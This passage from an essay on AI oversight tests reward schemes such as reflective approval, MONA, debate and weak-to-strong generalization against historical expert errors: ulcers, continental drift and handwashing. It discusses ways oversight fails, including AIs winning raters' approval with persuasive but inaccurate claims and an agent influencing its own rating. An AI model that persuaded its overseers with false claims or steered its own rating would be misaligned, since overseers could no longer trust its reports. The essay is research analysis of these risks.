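For ulcers, this reward would have favoured a trial without bismuth from the start. Experts who shared Peterson's doubts about bismuth would have given the Perth design a low ratio and an antibiotics-only design a high one. They could have had something like the Austrian result several years before 1993. The reward would have helped less with continental drift, because the tests with the highest ratios needed magnetic surveys of the ocean floor that did not exist in 1928. An agent at that time could at best have earned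 a modest reward for proposing weaker tests.

Experts can also be wrong about methods. In 1954 most gastroenterologists would probably have rated Palmer's study of 1,140 samples as excellent, because they thought he would very likely have found the bacteria if they were there. American geologists criticised Wegener partly for his method, and it is hard to tell how much of that criticism came from disliking his conclusion.

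A reward that ignores the experts' credence would also let an agent earn high marks by designing decisive tests for many hopeless theories, including N-rays and astrology. Someone has to decide which tests to pay for, and sceptical experts would regain their influence when they set the budget. The reward would still be useful if the developer first chose the questions, for example by asking for the best test of every claim that at least one in twenty specialists takes seriously. In June 1984 that rule would probably have included the bacterial theory.

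### Letting the experts think for longer

Reflective approval would have helped only if more thought, without new data, would have changed the experts' minds. In 1954, more thought could have led a gastroenterologist to doubt Palmer's study, but he would have needed new slides to see the bacteria.

By June 1984, a careful reading of Marshall and Warren could have raised a specialist's credence to 20 or 30 per cent. A credence of 5 per cent already justified the trial, so the main gain would have come after 1988, for patients deciding whether to try antibiotics.

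In 1928, longer thought about Jeffreys's calculation and the rival theory of land bridges might have led a sceptical geologist to give continental drift a 20 per cent chance of being right, enough to support more research. But an expert given longer to think may find better defences of his mistakes instead of correcting them. Jeffreys himself thought about drift for half a century and still rejected it.

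In Vienna, careful study of the two clinics' records would have supported keeping the handwashing. But Klein could not have learned about bacteria from the records, so he might reasonably have gone on rejecting Semmelweis's theory, and he would have found it just as embarrassing.

Developers can't observe what an expert would say after thinking about a question for a year. They can pay some experts to spend a week on a question and train the agent on those ratings, but the agent must extrapolate to longer periods. If most of its data are quick ratings, it may well predict that a year of thought wouldn't change the experts' minds.

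A more generous version lets the experts investigate as well as think. MONA allows approval to come from "prediction markets, tournaments, and entire research projects", as long as it doesn't depend on the outcome of the agent's action. A team with a research budget could have stained some slides with silver in 1954. But the experiment would then be the useful part, and the experts would still have to decide which doubtful claims deserve a research project.

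In Christiano's original proposal, the agent (Arthur, in the Arbital text) may also advise its overseer (Hugh) on how to rate it. This could supply the criticism that an expert thinking alone never hears, but it also gives the agent influence over its own rating.

### Letting two AIs argue before an expert

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, gives the expert a second adviser with the opposite incentive. A simple version goes like this:

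1. Two AIs receive the same question, and one argues for the claim while the other argues against it.
2. They take turns to present evidence and to point out flaws in each other's arguments.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and says how likely the claim is to be true.
4. Each AI's reward is higher the closer the judge ends up to its side.

The hope behind debate is that a false argument is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who couldn't have found a flaw alone can recognise it when an AI points it out. Debate also helps correct dissent more simply, because somebody argues for it every time. In June 1984 the judge would have heard that all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers carried the bacteria, but his credence that bacteria cause ulcers might have risen only from 5 to 25 per cent. Rewarding that change is therefore important, because he would still have named acid as the cause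 if asked for a plain verdict.

Debate would probably have helped the case for hand washing most. An AI arguing for washing could have answered the Paris editors with the second clinic's figures and the longer run of months. Debate looks less promising for continental drift. The American petroleum geologists heard both sides at length in 1926, and most of them did not change their minds. Two AIs could have argued better, but they would have had the same geological evidence.

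The judge's mistakes are a problem for the method. In 2025 Hilton and Irving, of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. They assume that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may replace the judge's answers on any set of up to a share ε of the questions. Alice wins only if her argument still holds whichever answers he changes.

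This protects people from accepting a false claim because of the judge's errors, but it makes correct dissent harder. Suppose ε is 1 per cent of 10,000 medical questions, and 20 of them concern bacteria in the stomach. Bob can change 100 answers, including all 20 of those, so Alice loses however good her evidence is. A commenter made the same objection with an example from computer science. The reply was that larger teams of experts could help to estimate the error rate, or that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. Hilton and Irving also point out that debaters may steer towards unusual questions on which people are wrong much more often.

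Judges must also decide how much several pieces of evidence are worth together. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate has no good way of combining correlated evidence. For example, the Perth and Houston ulcer trials both used bismuth, so one AI could present them as two successes and the other as one doubtful success repeated. Both would have a point, and the judge would have to choose a number in between. UK AISI also lists arguments with hard-to-find flaws among debate's open problems. Its researchers have designed a protocol to deal with them but haven't yet tested it in experiments.

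### Persuasive AIs

A debate judge can be persuaded by a bad argument, and recent AIs are very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations in which an AI or a person tried to change someone's mind, mostly about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The AIs still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

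Most of the AIs' advantage over the debaters seems to have come from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and length, they made about 12 and only tied with the debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

These results help correct and mistaken dissent alike. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 rejected claims are correct, and an AI wins its raters over on 30 per cent of the claims they reject, whether true or false. It then gains approval for 6 correct claims and 294 mistaken ones. If each correct claim brings people a gain of 100 and each mistaken one a loss of only 5, the net result is a loss of 870.

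The experiments used survey participants, and gastroenterologists judging a claim about ulcers might be harder to fool. There is a little evidence for this, since the AIs' lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). The AIs' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. In a debate both sides would have an AI, which should cancel much of the advantage of volume, and a word limit would reduce it further. Neither measure favors the true side unless the judge can check claims, so an expert judge should see the biopsy slides as well as what the two AIs write about them.

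### Hoping the model corrects its raters

Perhaps the developer doesn't need to fix the ratings. A strong model trained on a weaker teacher's answers can end up more accurate than the teacher. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by training large models on the answers of small ones. They measured success by

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

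where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the same student trained on correct answers. On standard language tasks, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. With an extra training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, the median for the widest gap rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. But the task closest to approval training was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and there the students usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

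How much a student improves on its teacher depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Burns and colleagues gave students labels that were equally inaccurate but contained different kinds of errors. When the errors were random, students averaged them out and did much better than their labels. When the errors followed a pattern that students could easily reproduce, they largely copied them. A profession's shared belief that ulcers aren't infectious follows such a pattern, and a model can learn it from a few examples. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models may imitate human mistakes more readily than the students imitated small models' mistakes, because future models learn from so much human writing.

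Later theory supports this distinction. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed that students correct a teacher's mistakes when they can't fit them without making additional errors. A student can learn to blame acid without making such errors. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers with a systematic bias, such as recognising cows partly by the pasture behind them. Students reliably improved on such a teacher if unusual cases, such as a cow in a desert, were equally common in the teacher's training data and in the data it labelled. If they were more common in one than the other, students could fail to improve even with unlimited data.

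American geologists were in a similar position, having learned from northern rocks and then judged a theory about southern ones. The comparison is loose because the teachers in Liu and colleagues' model learned from noisy but unbiased labels, while the geologists had learned some false theories from their own teachers.

Hiring a variety of raters doesn't automatically expose a mistake they share. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) proved for a simple class of models that a student filters out the errors it can't represent and inherits the rest. Disagreement among its supervisors shows how their errors differ, but not what they have in common. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which every supervisor gives the same answers in both, but the best way to weight the supervisors differs. The situations can't be told apart with any amount of unlabelled data.

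A few correct answers can be enough to choose how much weight to give each supervisor. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how their answers differ, not on the size of the student. Old disputes could supply those answers. A developer in 1928 could have given more weight to geologists who had accepted, before most of their colleagues, that great sheets of rock in the Alps had been displaced. A developer in 1984 could have done the same with doctors who had been quick to accept that bacteria caused Legionnaires' disease. This would work only if good judgement in one dispute carries over to the next, which nobody has shown for these cases.

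Other researchers have tried to do without expert labels on difficult questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for the set of labels that is most consistent according to a model. But consistency can be a poor guide to truth. In one of the paper's examples, five people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written, and their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60 per cent accurate. In Thagard's simulation of a 1983 gastroenterologist, rejecting the bacterial theory of ulcers gave the most coherent set of beliefs, so a search for coherence might have chosen acid as the cause.

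*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods alongside others that train a model on easy questions in the hope that the training carries over to hard ones. Some of the tests used data in which something other than truth stood out. When the task was to sort political statements by accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Combining methods helped somewhat, but none was reliable. In a model trained on the medicine of 1984, "what doctors believe" could easily stand out more than "what is true". The tests used fairly small models without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models may do better.

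None of these methods can bring out a belief the model doesn't have. In 1954 an agent that had read everything in print would probably have agreed with Palmer, and would have needed new observations through a microscope to reach a different view.

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each change would have helped.

| Change | Ulcers | Continental drift | Hand washing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards | Strong once a trial or treatment begins, if relapses count | Weak in 1928, with almost nothing to measure | Strong, if the hospital counts deaths honestly |
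| Delayed ratings | Wait of about 10 years | Wait of over 50 years | Wait of over 30 years |
| Rating methods | Strong from 1984, but misled by Palmer's study in 1954 | Modest, since the decisive test wasn't yet possible | Strong, through a comparison of washed and unwashed hands |
| Reflective approval | Useful for treatment after 1988 | Enough for more research, at least among open-minded raters | Supports washing but not the theory |
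| Debate | Gets the evidence heard, but probably no verdict for bacteria in 1984 | Weak, since geologists had already debated it | Useful, because the records could answer the main objection |
| Learning from weaker labels | Unlikely to correct a belief that nearly all raters share | Possible with raters from several countries and some settled disputes | Possible with British raters, unlikely with Viennese ones alone |
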